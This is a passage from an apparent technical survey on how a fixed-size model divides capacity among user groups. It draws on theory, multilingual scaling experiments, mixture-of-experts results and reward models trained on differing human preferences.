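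When the rule is applied to user groups, each group's weight is its share of the data. Suppose the blunt group supplies 60% of the data, the Swahili group supplies 10%, and each has only part of the capacity it could use. At the optimum, the last unit of capacity given to each group must then lower the loss six times as much on a Swahili example as on a blunt one. If the ratio is below six, moving capacity from the Swahili group to the blunt group lowers the average loss. In principle, someone who could measure these gains in a trained model could infer the groups' relative weights without knowing how the developer mixed the data. For a group with no capacity, or with all it can use, the measurement would only give a limit on its weight.

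Whether features share dimensions depends on how returns change as a feature gets more capacity. With increasing returns, splitting a dimension is wasteful, so every feature gets a full dimension or none. With diminishing returns, several features may each get part of one. Scherlis and colleagues find that returns diminish when features are rare. Interference between two features that share a dimension causes errors, but these errors matter less if each feature is usually absent.

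They work this out for a one-layer network with squared activations. In an example with six features and three dimensions, five features are equally important and the sixth varies in importance. If every feature is present in half of the inputs and its values are evenly spread, their formulas imply that the network ignores the sixth feature when it is less than about 0.85 times as important as the others, and gives it a full dimension when it is more than about 1.16 times as important. If every feature is present in only a tenth of the inputs, the limits are about 0.18 and 2.1. Between the limits, the sixth feature gets part of a dimension. If features are present in 60% of inputs or more, there is no middle range, and the three most important features get all the capacity.

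Features that serve different groups may rarely occur together, since someone writing in Swahili is seldom writing in French in the same message. A network could then store these features in overlapping dimensions without excluding anyone, which may help small groups. But the calculation scales up rare features so that they vary as much overall as common ones. Real training sets don't do this for small groups, whose features are both rarer and less important to the average loss. The toy network is also far simpler than a language model. The budget rule needs weaker assumptions. It assumes that more capacity never makes the loss worse, and that every division within the limits can be achieved by some setting of the parameters.

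### A limit on the total

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, derives a limit that doesn't assume a linear network. It measures what a shared representation reveals in bits, where one bit is enough to settle a yes/no question whose answers are equally likely. Khan calls it the capacity-redundancy inequality:

total information about the groups' answers ≤ shared capacity + what the answers have in common

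The left side is the sum, over all groups, of the information the representation carries about the answer each group wants. Shared capacity is the most information about the input that the representation can carry. What the answers have in common is measured by the number of bits needed to record each group's answer separately, minus the number needed to record them all together.

Suppose three groups each need the answer to a different yes/no question, with yes and no equally likely, and the representation can carry two bits. If the questions are unrelated, recording the answers together saves nothing, so the groups get at most two bits in total and at least one group gets no more than two thirds of a bit. If the three answers always agree, recording them separately takes three bits and recording them together takes one, which saves two bits. One bit of capacity is then enough to give all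 three groups their answers. The groups receive three bits in total, which is the most the inequality allows, since one bit of capacity plus the two bits saved is three.

If capacity stays fixed as a developer adds unrelated groups, the average information per group falls in inverse proportion to the number of groups. Keeping every group at the same level requires capacity to grow in proportion to their number. The inequality allows capacity to be divided in different ways. With two bits and three groups, two groups could get one bit each and the third nothing, or all three could get two thirds of a bit. The division depends on the weights and on how training proceeds.

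Khan applies the inequality to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common kind of adapter that leaves a large table of parameters fixed and adds to it the product of two much thinner tables. The width of the thin tables, called the rank, corresponds to r in the linear network. Under some assumptions about noise, the adapter's capacity grows at most in proportion to its rank, so one adapter shared by many unrelated tasks needs a higher rank for each task added. The alternative is to group similar tasks, which Khan identifies by comparing their gradients, and give each group its own adapter. In a linear model with normally distributed data, the cosine between two tasks' gradients, after a correction for how the inputs vary, has the same sign as the correlation between their answers.

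According to the theory, separate adapters do better when the interference they remove exceeds the shared information they give up. In Khan's experiments with BERT, an older language model, separate adapters beat a shared one of the same total rank, by a wide margin on twelve emotion labels and by about one point out of 100 on eight mixed language tasks. But limited capacity doesn't fully explain the results. On the emotion labels, the shared adapter's score fell from 0.744 at rank 4 to 0.682 at rank 32, even though a higher rank should ease a shortage of capacity. A single representation with the whole budget could also hold the separate ones side by side, so splitting the budget can't beat the best possible shared representation in terms of information alone. Some of the separate adapters' advantage probably came from easier training.

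### Why another language may need little room

According to the inequality, the capacity a new group needs depends on how much it has in common with the groups already served, and languages have a lot in common. People have often blamed limited capacity for the curse of multilinguality, the tendency of a fixed-size model to get worse as it covers more languages. *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proves that one kind of capacity, the number of dimensions in a model's embeddings, need not be the obstacle. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent texts inside a model. The minimum number of dimensions they need to handle L languages well grows in proportion to the logarithm of L, so going from 100 languages to 10,000 adds no more dimensions than going from 1 to 100.

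Their definition of handling languages well has three conditions:

- Within each language, concepts have the same order of similarity as in a good reference space. If "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" there, the same must hold in German.
- A concept in one language is closer to its translation in any other language than to any different concept.
- The embeddings of any two concepts, or of one concept in two languages, stay a fixed minimum distance apart, however many languages there are.

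The proof builds a space that meets the conditions by taking the list of numbers for each concept and attaching a short list that encodes the language. Texts in the same language share a code, so the code doesn't change which of their concepts are more alike. The codes of different languages must be similar enough that a change of language matters less than a change of concept, but different enough to tell apart. The number of such codes that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the dimensions needed grow only logarithmically with the number of languages. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages, roughly the number in the world. Language models typically use hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A second proof shows that no method can make the growth slower than logarithmic.

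This is consistent with the three-group example, where each group needed its own dimension because the groups' needs were unrelated. Here, all languages share one set of concepts with the same relations between them, so each new language adds only a code. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that the network needs more capacity if some concepts exist in only a few languages or if languages relate the same concepts differently.

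The proof also doesn't address how hard it is to put each sentence in the right place. A model has to learn Swahili vocabulary and grammar before it can place a Swahili sentence near its English translation, and it stores that knowledge in its parameters. The proof is about the number of dimensions in the embeddings, not the number of parameters needed to compute them. It doesn't show that training finds the space it describes, either. When Bafna and colleagues trained small networks on up to 100 languages, both the similarity within languages and the matching between them got worse in four of eight set-ups. The other four had mostly kept the amount of text high for the languages they tested. The Swahili group may therefore do badly because there is too little text, or because the model has too few parameters to learn the language, even if the embeddings have enough dimensions.

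The proof is at most an analogy for groups that differ in taste, and nobody has proved a similar result for preferences. Blunt and gentle feedback on the same presentation can share most of their content, so the network might need few extra dimensions for tone. But two groups that disagree about which facts belong in an answer have less in common than two languages do.

### Outcomes that no weights can produce

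A developer who dislikes how a model divides its capacity can change the groups' weights. In the three-group example, the Swahili group gets no capacity while its weight is below the gentle group's, and it takes all of the gentle group's capacity once its weight is higher. When the two weights are equal, every division between the groups gives the same total, so the weights don't determine the division.

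Hu and colleagues show that the problem can be worse when needs overlap. They study the same kind of linear network, with squared error and the same inputs for every task. If the shared block is narrower than the number of tasks, the Pareto front generally includes outcomes that are not the best solution for any choice of weights. They analyse widths of 1 and of one less than the number of tasks. With a width of 1 and k tasks, the achievable outcomes form 2^(k−1) curved surfaces, and a balanced outcome can lie in the valley where surfaces meet. Optimising a weighted sum always leads to a point higher up on one of the surfaces instead.

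With a width of 1, whether weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front depends on the signs of the correlations between the tasks' best predictions. Weighted sums can reach all of it if reversing the signs of some tasks' predictions removes every negative correlation. With two tasks, a negative correlation does no harm, since an output stage can reverse the sign of one prediction. With three tasks that are all negatively correlated, no set of reversals works, because reversing one task leaves the other two negatively correlated.

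For example, suppose three groups have equally strong needs, every pair has a cosine of −0.4, and the shared block has a width of 1. The calculation gives these results:

| Method | Need captured for each group | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, best case for the worst-served group | 93%, 23%, 23% | 23% |
| Best single network for the worst-served group | 53%, 30%, 30% | 30% |
| Random choice among three networks, each favouring one group | 47%, 47%, 47% on average | 47% |

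No weighting of the groups' losses gives the worst-served group more than 23%, although one network of the same size could give it 30%. Even if a developer found that network by another method, it would not be optimal for any set of weights. As a remedy, Hu and colleagues propose choosing at random among several networks. This averages the networks' losses and fills in the valleys in the front, so weighted sums can reach every point on the new front. In the table, the random choice does better than the best single network for every group except the one that network favours, but its three networks use three times as many parameters. Any one user would still get very good service some of the time and poor service the rest.

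Researchers also tested the theory on data from a robot arm. They trained linear networks of width 1 to predict three of the forces in the arm, using 100,000 random sets of task weights. The solutions clustered where the network predicted one or two of the forces well, leaving a large area of more balanced outcomes empty. Two methods that adjust the task weights during training instead of fixing them in advance found solutions in that area.

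It is uncertain how far this applies to large models. The proofs cover only linear networks at those two widths, and the robot data were chosen because they violate the condition on signs. In experiments on ordinary nonlinear networks, other researchers found that weighted sums with carefully tuned weights matched or beat the specialized methods. Hu and colleagues discuss these experiments and consider them valuable.

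## Experiments that add languages to a fixed-size model

The theory describes a model too small to serve everyone fully, and researchers have measured that situation most carefully with languages as the user groups. Software can sort text by language, so researchers know each group's share of the data and can change it. They can test every group the same way, usually by measuring the loss on text the model did not see in training. They can also train a separate model of the same size on one language alone, which is the comparison that the definition of binding capacity requires.

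A model can identify the language of a message, but it can't tell from the presenter's message which tone the presenter wants. Experiments on languages can therefore show the effects of limited capacity, conflicting updates and scarce data, but they reveal little about unresolved disagreement. A language also probably takes up more capacity than a taste, because it has its own vocabulary and grammar.

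### How the curse of multilinguality got its name

In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019), Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, a set of questions in 15 languages about whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages raised accuracy, mostly in languages with little text. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language, and overall accuracy dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

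They then widened the model as they added languages, from 768 dimensions for 7 languages to 960 for 30 and 1,152 for 100. The 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but the 100-language model still lagged. They attribute the remaining gap to the vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens the model can read and write. It had 150,000 entries in every model, so with 100 languages each had fewer entries. In a separate test, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and narrowed the rest of the network to keep the parameter count the same. Average accuracy rose by 2.8%, so one part of a network can be too small even when increasing its size doesn't require more parameters in total.

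Other researchers had mostly reported harm to languages with a lot of text, and Wang and colleagues checked whether languages with less text were harmed too. They trained models on one language alone or on that language plus English, and tested them on tasks such as finding the names of people and places. The single-language models did better in every language except Swahili. On the name-finding task, adding English lowered the Telugu score from 82.1 to 76.2 out of 100, although the Telugu corpus had only 0.3 million sentences, and raised the Swahili score from 85.1 to 86.1.

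To separate the size of a corpus from the language itself, they cut the French and Russian corpora, which had 16.2 million and 13.1 million sentences, to 100,000 sentences each. The effect of sharing reversed:

| Corpus | Trained alone | Trained with English |
|---|---|---|
| French, full | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| French, cut | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| Russian, full | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| Russian, cut | 82.4 | 82.7 |

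Sharing a model can therefore hurt a language when it has plenty of text and help the same language when it has little. In these models, sharing seems to go from helping to hurting at a few hundred thousand sentences, since Swahili gained with 0.2 million while Telugu and Hindi lost with 0.3 and 0.5 million. The models were small, and the threshold would probably be different in larger ones.

English did worse when paired with Russian (75.8) than with French (78.6), which suggests that a more distant partner language interferes more. But cutting the partner language's corpus barely changed the English score. This is surprising if the capacity a group needs depends on its share of the data, though the researchers' sampling rule can give small corpora more than their natural share.

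### Gains and losses by language size

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) provide the most systematic evidence on size in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*. They trained over 10,000 small models covering 252 languages, and varied the model's size, how much text it had in a target language, how much text they added from ten other languages, and how similar those languages were to the target.

Losses in different languages aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the language, its corpus and how the tokenizer splits the text. Chang and colleagues therefore kept one tokenizer for each language and compared losses only within a language. They measured how a single-language model's loss falls as its corpus grows, then converted each multilingual model's loss into the amount of text a single-language model would need to match it. If a model trained on 1 million Swahili tokens plus other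 languages does as well as one trained on 1.2 million Swahili tokens alone, adding the other languages helped as much as 20% more Swahili text would have.

| Language's own text | Smallest model (8.7 million parameters) | Largest model (45.8 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens, with the most helpful additions | Like having 12% more text | Like having 33% more text |
| 1 billion tokens, plus 1 billion from other languages | Like losing 88% of the text | Like losing 63% of the text |

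The larger model did better in both rows, as expected if the smaller one was short of capacity. Languages with 10 million tokens of their own generally did worse when a billion tokens in other languages were added, except in the largest models.

The best gain, 33%, is equivalent to 330,000 extra tokens in the small language, but it took 100 million tokens in similar languages to produce, about 300 for each token gained. The harm to a large language is equivalent to losing some 630 million tokens. The small language's gain didn't necessarily matter less, since extra text improves a model's predictions much more in a language that has little. But a developer who wants to help a small language may do better by finding more text in it, as Chang and colleagues recommend where that is practical.

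Adding similar languages helped languages with little text by up to 33%, compared with up to 22% for dissimilar ones. Grammatical similarity alone accounted for 24.2% of the variation in results, and including geographic closeness and shared vocabulary raised this only to 26.4%. For languages with a lot of text, however, similar languages did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones. Chang and colleagues call this surprising, and it conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that English did better with French than with Russian.

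### Which languages help which

Chang and colleagues warned that their models were tiny by commercial standards. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, extended these measurements with 774 training runs on models from 10 million to 8 billion parameters. Some runs used one language, some a pair, and some a mixture of up to about 400, while others continued training a multilingual model on a single language. The researchers evaluated the models in 48 languages.

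They measure how much a source language, such as French, helps a target language, such as Spanish, with a transfer score:

1. Train a model with 2 billion parameters on 42 billion tokens of Spanish and record its loss.
2. Train a second model of the same size on a mixture that is half Spanish and half French.
3. Count the tokens that the second model needs to reach the first model's loss.

score = 2 − (tokens the two-language model needs / 42 billion)

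If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them Spanish, it has used as many Spanish tokens as the first model, 42 billion. The score is 0, and the French text has neither helped nor hurt. A total of 63 billion tokens gives a score of 0.5, which means positive transfer, and 105 billion gives −0.5, which means interference.

Most language pairs showed interference. The average score was −0.23 for languages that share a writing system and −0.39 for those that don't. By the definition, a score of −0.23 means the two-language model needs about 12% more text in the target language, and −0.39 means about 20% more. Closely related languages did better, with positive transfer among Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese, between Swedish and Norwegian, and between Indonesian and Malay. English was among the five most helpful sources for 19 of 30 target languages.

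Longpre and colleagues publish the transfer scores as a 38-by-38 matrix of languages, which has 1,444 combinations. They measured only 80 of these directly according to the main text, or 90 according to the appendix, which describes 45 two-language models that each give a score in both directions. They estimated the rest from experiments that needed less compute. Each experiment took a model trained on 420 languages, trained it further on one language, and recorded how its loss changed on the others. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the measured scores from those changes.

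The predictions accounted for 85% of the variation in scores on measured pairs left out of the fit. But all the measured pairs come from ten languages with moderate or large amounts of text. One of the paper's most worrying results for small groups is that languages such as Urdu and Pashto interfere with every other language in the matrix. Neither is among the ten, so that result depends on estimates the researchers could not check against languages like these.

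One language often helped another without being helped in return. Across all pairs, the correlation between the score from A to B and the score from B to A was −0.11, close to zero. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, but Chinese and Farsi did not, nor did Russian and Vietnamese. Scores were similar in both directions mainly when the two languages shared a family and a writing system.

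Longpre and colleagues compared three ways of training for each of six languages: on its own text with its own vocabulary, on its own text with a shared vocabulary, and on a mixture of over 400 languages. For the same computing budget, sharing raised the loss, and it did so most for English, even though English supplied 5% of the mixture and no other language supplied more than about 1.4%. The researchers conclude that English benefits less from other languages than they benefit from English.

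Predicting how well a model will do in one language also requires knowing what else was in the training data. A formula the researchers fitted using only the amount of text in that language explained 70% of the variation in loss, and including text in other languages raised this to 98%.

### A formula for the cost of more languages

For a separate set of experiments, Longpre and colleagues trained models of eleven sizes on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages, with equal data shares. They fitted this law to the results:

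loss = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the language whose loss the formula predicts. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are fitted constants.

The second term is the part of the loss due to limited capacity. Its exponent, 0.11, is positive, so interference increases this term as the model covers more languages. Doubling the number of languages raises it by about 8%, and going from 1 language to 50 raises it by about 54%. The third term is the part due to limited data. Its exponent, −0.04, is negative, so the term shrinks as languages are added. This is positive transfer, in which text in other languages partly substitutes for text in a given language. Doubling the number of languages lowers the third term by about 3%, and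 going from 1 to 50 lowers it by about 14%.

Suppose a developer serves 10 languages and wants to serve 40 without making any of the first 10 worse. The capacity term would rise by a factor of 4^0.11, or about 1.17, and using 1.4 times as many parameters would bring it back down with the least compute. The data term would fall to about 0.95 of its earlier value, so each language would need 32% fewer tokens. With four times as many languages, total tokens would rise by a factor of 4 × 0.685, or 2.74. Training compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so it would rise by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74, or about 3.8.

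Training four separate models for 10 languages each would, by the same law, need four times the compute and four times the parameters. Sharing one model saves only about 4% of the training compute, but it cuts the number of parameters to store from four times the original to 1.4 times.

The law also shows when adding languages does harm. The published multipliers imply that α is about 0.45 and β about 0.15. If the developer had divided the original budget efficiently between parameters and tokens, capacity would account for about a quarter of the loss above L∞ and data for the other three quarters. The outcome then depends on what stays fixed as the number of languages quadruples:

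- If the model keeps its size and each language keeps its number of tokens, the capacity term rises by 17% and the data term falls by 5%. Since the data term is three times as large, the two changes nearly cancel.
- If the model keeps its size and the total number of tokens stays fixed, each language gets a quarter of its earlier tokens. Both terms then rise by about 16%.

Under this law, much of the apparent curse comes from spreading the same amount of training over more languages. A small model trained on a lot of text would still do worse in the first case, because capacity would account for more of its loss.

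These are averages, and the law assigns the same penalty to every added language. Based on the transfer scores, adding Portuguese to a model that already has Spanish should carry a smaller penalty than adding Chinese. The law also assumes equal data shares, which real training mixtures rarely have, and does not account for the diminishing value of repeated text.

### Twelve languages in one small model

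Rahbar (2026), in *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, tested a much smaller task. Lexical normalization means rewriting informal spellings in their standard form, so that "tmrw" becomes "tomorrow". Rahbar trained models of the same design, each with 1.49 million parameters, on every number of languages from 1 to 12. Two of the twelve datasets mix languages, Indonesian with English and Turkish with German. The 390 training runs used different combinations of languages and three random starts.

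The score is the model's improvement over copying every word unchanged, as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that introduces more errors than it fixes scores below zero. The model always scored below zero in Spanish and Italian, so Rahbar left them out of the main average. The other ten languages averaged 0.312 when the model was trained on each one alone, 0.316 when it was trained on pairs, and 0.191 when it was trained on all twelve, about 40% below the peak. English did best alone, at 0.384, and fell to 0.088 with all twelve. Turkish, which had the smallest dataset, did best in groups of six.

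In this experiment each language kept all its own data as others were added, so a loss of data per language cannot explain the decline. The total amount of data did grow, so Rahbar tested whether that mattered by capping the total number of training words, which gave a model with twelve languages no more data than a model with one. With this cap, the average score fell by 52% instead of 40%, and the best number of languages dropped from an average of 2.5 to 2.1.

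Rahbar concludes that the decline comes from many languages sharing one model, not from the amount of data. The control only partly supports this, because the cap leaves less data for each language as more are added, and a shortage of data would also steepen the decline. Comparing the two experiments suggests that extra data offset some, but not all, of the decline caused by sharing.

Rahbar uses "capacity" to cover several possible causes that the experiment cannot separate, including less training per language. Each run had at most 8,000 steps of 256 words, or about 2 million words. That allows up to 58 passes over the English data alone but only about 7 over all twelve datasets, so some of the decline could come from too little training.

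Part of it may be unresolved disagreement, which is rare in experiments on languages. The model reads one word at a time, and its vocabulary has no marker for the language. A lone "u" should become "you" in English, but in Croatian it means "in" and should stay as it is. A larger model could not fix that conflict, although a language label could. Rahbar didn't test this, so the number of affected words is unknown.

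Spanish and Italian had the opposite pattern. Both did worst when trained alone, and Spanish did least badly with 10 languages and Italian with 8. They also had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, about 550 for Spanish and 920 for Italian, and Rahbar suggests that this shortage explains the failures. Neither a language's similarity to the others nor the size of its dataset reliably predicted how many partners it needed, although ten languages are too few to settle the question.

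### Who gains and who pays

In these experiments, the languages that gain are usually small ones, especially if the other languages are related to them, while large ones get worse. This pattern is clearest in small models and when languages have equal shares of the data. A developer can protect a large language by keeping its amount of data fixed. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that covered between 25 and 400 languages, with a fixed amount of English data. English did not get worse as the number of languages grew. But the total budget was fixed at 100 billion tokens, so each added language reduced the data shares of the other non-English languages.

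The same work concludes that the curse depends less on the number of languages than on limited capacity and the quality and distribution of the data. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of how to select text for a multilingual dataset of 20 trillion tokens, goes further and argues that poor data often causes what looks like a limit on capacity. If so, noisy text in small languages caused some of the harm in earlier experiments, and better text could reduce that harm without a larger model.

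Poor data doesn't explain all of the losses, though. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) tested models that read text as images, and kept the data and compute for each language fixed as it added languages. Results in the four original languages still fell on all five benchmarks, and a larger model trained on many languages more than recovered the losses. Adding languages in a familiar script hurt results about as much as adding languages in new scripts, whereas Longpre and colleagues found an advantage for languages that share a script.

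Whether a group would be better off with its own model depends heavily on how much text it has. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained from scratch on one language with models that started from a multilingual one and continued training in that language. The models that started from the multilingual one did better at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The comparison doesn't count the trillion tokens used to train the multilingual model. In their dataset, English has 2.8 trillion distinct tokens, Russian 705 billion and French 363 billion, all enough to reach that point without repeating text. Swahili has 770 million, less than 1% of what it would need.

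## Experiments that enlarge or shrink the model

If a group gets poor results because the model has too few parameters, a larger model trained on the same data should give it better results, and removing parameters should give it worse ones. Researchers have tried both. Larger models remove much of the interference between languages, but they help much less when people want different answers to the same question.

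### Larger models on the same mixture

Some early evidence comes from machine translation. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, found that whether languages help or hurt one another depends largely on the size of the model, the amount of data, and each language pair's share of that data. Substantial interference appeared mainly when the model was very small for the amount of text, and standard designs with fewer than a billion parameters were large enough to remove most of it. Adjusting the data shares was still key to balancing interference between languages with little text and languages with a lot.

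Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, ran a similar test on preferences. They used five sets of human comparisons, which covered helpfulness, harmlessness, chats with an assistant, answers based on web searches, and summaries. For each model size, they trained a separate reward model on each set and one shared reward model on all five, resampling the data so that each set supplied about 40,000 comparisons. Accuracy is the fraction of held-out comparisons in which the model scores the preferred response higher, so guessing gives 50%. The table shows their results averaged over the five sets.

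| Reward model | Accuracy, separate models | Accuracy, shared model | Calibration error, separate | Calibration error, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 65.5% | 62.6% | 0.036 | 0.054 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 64.0% | 0.034 | 0.046 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 69.4% | 70.1% | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0.028 | 0.056 |

Sharing lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 2.9 points but did not, on average, lower the accuracy of the two largest. Size isn't the only difference between them, since the smallest is a Pythia model and the two largest are Llama 2 models, which may have had better pretraining. But within the Pythia family, doubling the size halved the drop in accuracy. Increasing Llama 2 from 7 to 13 billion parameters brought no further benefit from sharing, and Zeng and colleagues conclude that both Llama models already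 had enough capacity for these datasets.

Even the larger models did not serve every set equally well. At 7 billion parameters, sharing raised accuracy on the web-search answers by 4.9 points but lowered it on harmlessness by 2.1 points and on helpfulness by 1.0. The web-search set was the smallest of the five and gained the most, as the languages with the least data did.

Larger reward models probably coped with all five sets because the prompts differ from set to set. A request to summarize a post shows that the summary raters' standards apply, so a model with enough capacity can learn all five standards and use the right one. Averaging the scores of the five separate models, which ignores the kind of prompt, gave an accuracy of only 58% at 7 billion parameters, perhaps partly because those models score on different scales.

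However, sharing increased the reward models' calibration error at every size, and more for the Llama models than for the Pythia ones. Calibration error is the average gap between a reward model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are right. The researchers also found that reward models tend to give extreme scores. In the odds formula for the 70/30 split between blunt and gentle replies, exaggerated scores would act like a larger k and push the language model further toward the majority's reply. So a shared reward model can match the accuracy of separate ones and still leave a minority with less than its share.

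### From 12 languages to 200

The most detailed test of extra capacity uses mixtures of experts. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained 64 models, one for every combination of four sizes, four numbers of experts (1, 4, 16 and 32) and four numbers of languages (1, 12, 50 and 200). A model with one expert is a dense network. In the others, a router sends each token to one expert in each block, so adding experts increases the number of stored parameters without much changing the number used per token. For example, a model that uses 190 million parameters per token stores 190 million with one expert and 2.17 billion with 32.

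The researchers measured how much worse a model does on the original 12 languages when it is trained on 200. They compared models at the same number of training tokens in each language, so a shortage of text in the original languages could not explain the difference. They calculated the penalty as a language's loss in the 200-language model minus its loss in the 12-language model, averaged over the 12 languages and four model sizes.

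| Experts | Penalty, 12 to 200 languages | Penalty, 50 to 200 languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0796 | 0.0359 |
| 4 | 0.0648 | 0.0188 |
| 16 | 0.0321 | −0.0017 |
| 32 | 0.0135 | −0.0046 |

A penalty of 0.0796 means that the 200-language model typically gives the correct next token about 8% less probability. With 32 experts, the penalty is 83% smaller, and the difference in probability is just over 1%. The negative numbers in the last column mean that the original 50 languages did slightly better, on average, with 150 others in the mixture.

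The result held up in most checks. At one model size, the researchers repeated the training with two more random starts, and 32 experts reduced the penalty by 66% to 84% across the three runs. When they changed which 12 languages the smaller mixture contained, the reductions were 77% to 93%. They also repeated the whole grid with a fixed learning rate, in case the rate they had set for each number of experts had caused the result, and the penalty disappeared entirely.

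Extra experts matter more as training continues. Among the largest models, which use 590 million parameters per token, those trained on 200 languages at first had a lower loss on the original 12 than those trained on only 12. Later they had a higher loss, and this reversal came after about 2.7 times as much compute with 32 experts as with one. This fits the finding of Shaham and colleagues that a model is too small only relative to its training data. Early in training, text in the other languages teaches the model things it would not otherwise know yet, and interference outweighs this benefit only later.

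When the number of languages rose from 50 to 200 in the dense model, languages with a lot of text lost 0.046 on average, and those with little text lost 0.022. With 32 experts, languages with a lot of text lost only 0.006, and those with little text gained 0.018.

The researchers found no consistent sign that each expert takes on a few languages. Covering more languages didn't reliably make the choice of expert depend more on the language, and the models whose choices depended more on the language weren't reliably the ones that gained. Extra experts seem to add capacity that the languages share, without reserving any of it for one language.

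The result has several limits. The models are small, using at most 590 million parameters per token in the main experiments, about an eighth of what the K2 Team's mixture-of-experts model uses. Lower loss also didn't always mean better answers. Extra experts raised accuracy on a grammar test more with 200 languages than with 12, but raised it less on two tests of choosing how a story or passage continues. The models compared in these tests had the same total amount of training text, so the 200-language models had less text per language. And although extra experts add little arithmetic per token, models with 32 experts took about 1.7 times as many hours on the researchers' hardware as dense ones.

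### Restoring the average and restoring every language

If a developer wants to expand from 50 languages to 200 without making the original 50 worse, how much more compute does it need? Dag and colleagues took a model with 50 languages and 32 experts as the starting point and gave three answers, which depend on what counts as "without making them worse":

- Giving each original language as many training tokens as before takes about 1.75 times the compute.
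- Bringing the average loss of the original 50 back to its earlier level takes about 1.92 times.
- Bringing every one of the 50 back to its earlier loss, or below it, takes about 2.32 times.

At 1.92 times the compute, the average loss returns to its original level, but only 18 languages do as well as before or better. The other 32 have a higher loss, including some with a lot of text and some with little. A developer who tracks only the average would stop there, using about a sixth less compute than the 2.32 times needed to keep all 50 languages from getting worse. The 2.32 figure comes from the configurations the researchers trained, so another configuration may achieve this with less compute.

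The average gives each of the 50 languages equal weight, so Samoan counts as much as Mandarin, though Mandarin has far more speakers. Weighting languages by number of speakers would give a different answer to how much compute is enough, and either average could hide losses for particular languages.

### Interference that a larger model did not remove

Li, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, found that enlarging the model did not eliminate interference between tasks. The tasks use graphs, which are networks of connected items such as the users of a social site. Each task is to predict whether a user belongs to a particular community, given a few known members. The researchers trained a shared model on pairs of tasks, with a separate output stage for each task, and compared the results with those of models trained on one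 task. Performance on a given task improved or worsened depending on which task it was paired with.

They then chose one task on YouTube data and the partner task that harmed it most, and widened the shared network in steps from 32 to 2,048 dimensions. The harm persisted at every width, and also in a more powerful kind of network. The two tasks had their own output stages, so the network did not have to give one answer for both. By the width condition for simple networks, 2,048 dimensions should be ample for two tasks.

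Li and colleagues attribute the harm to the way graph networks combine information. These networks predict something about a user partly from that user's connections, and communities differ greatly in how their members connect to the rest of the site. A way of combining information that suits one community can therefore make predictions about another less accurate. A network wide enough to combine it in both ways may exist, but training on the average of the two losses did not find one. The test paired a single task with its worst partner, so it shows that interference can survive a 64-fold increase in width but not how often this happens.

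The results on human preferences are more relevant to an assistant. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. In each pair, the preferred answer was the one with more net votes. They then tested the models on comparisons from elsewhere, of three kinds:

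- In adversarial tests, one answer contained a deliberate flaw, such as a factual error or a reply that was off the topic. Loss fell steadily with more training at every model size.
- In objective tests, such as mathematics and coding, one answer was correct. The smallest model improved on none of the six tests, and the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them.
- In subjective tests, the preferred answer was the one that people, or an AI model following guidelines, had liked better. Loss soon stopped falling or even rose with more training. The smallest model differed clearly from the others, but the models with 7 and 72 billion parameters did about equally well.

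The researchers suggest that the reward model had learned different tastes from those the subjective tests measured. StackExchange voters and the raters in the tests may weigh brevity against detail differently, and raters also disagree with one another. To check how much style mattered, the researchers measured each answer's length and counted its lists, headers and bold passages. They then combined these four features with the reward model's score in a simple statistical model, which removes most of the disadvantage of having the wrong stylistic taste. With this adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, except on comparisons labelled by GPT-4, where it was still slightly behind. The adjustment changed little on comparisons from expert annotators who followed strict guidelines.

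Style therefore explains why the larger model had seemed no better, but not why further training didn't help. The researchers suspect the reason is that the voters' preferences still conflict with the raters' in ways the study did not measure.

The conflict appears more directly in an experiment where a language model wrote 256 answers to each question and the reward model picked one. As training on the votes continued, the reward model picked shorter answers. Two benchmarks then evaluated the chosen answers, each using an AI model as the judge. On Arena Hard, whose judge was told to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million training pairs. On Alpaca Eval, whose judge was told only to choose the output that people would prefer, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million. If the two judges were two groups of users, no amount of this training would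 be best for both.

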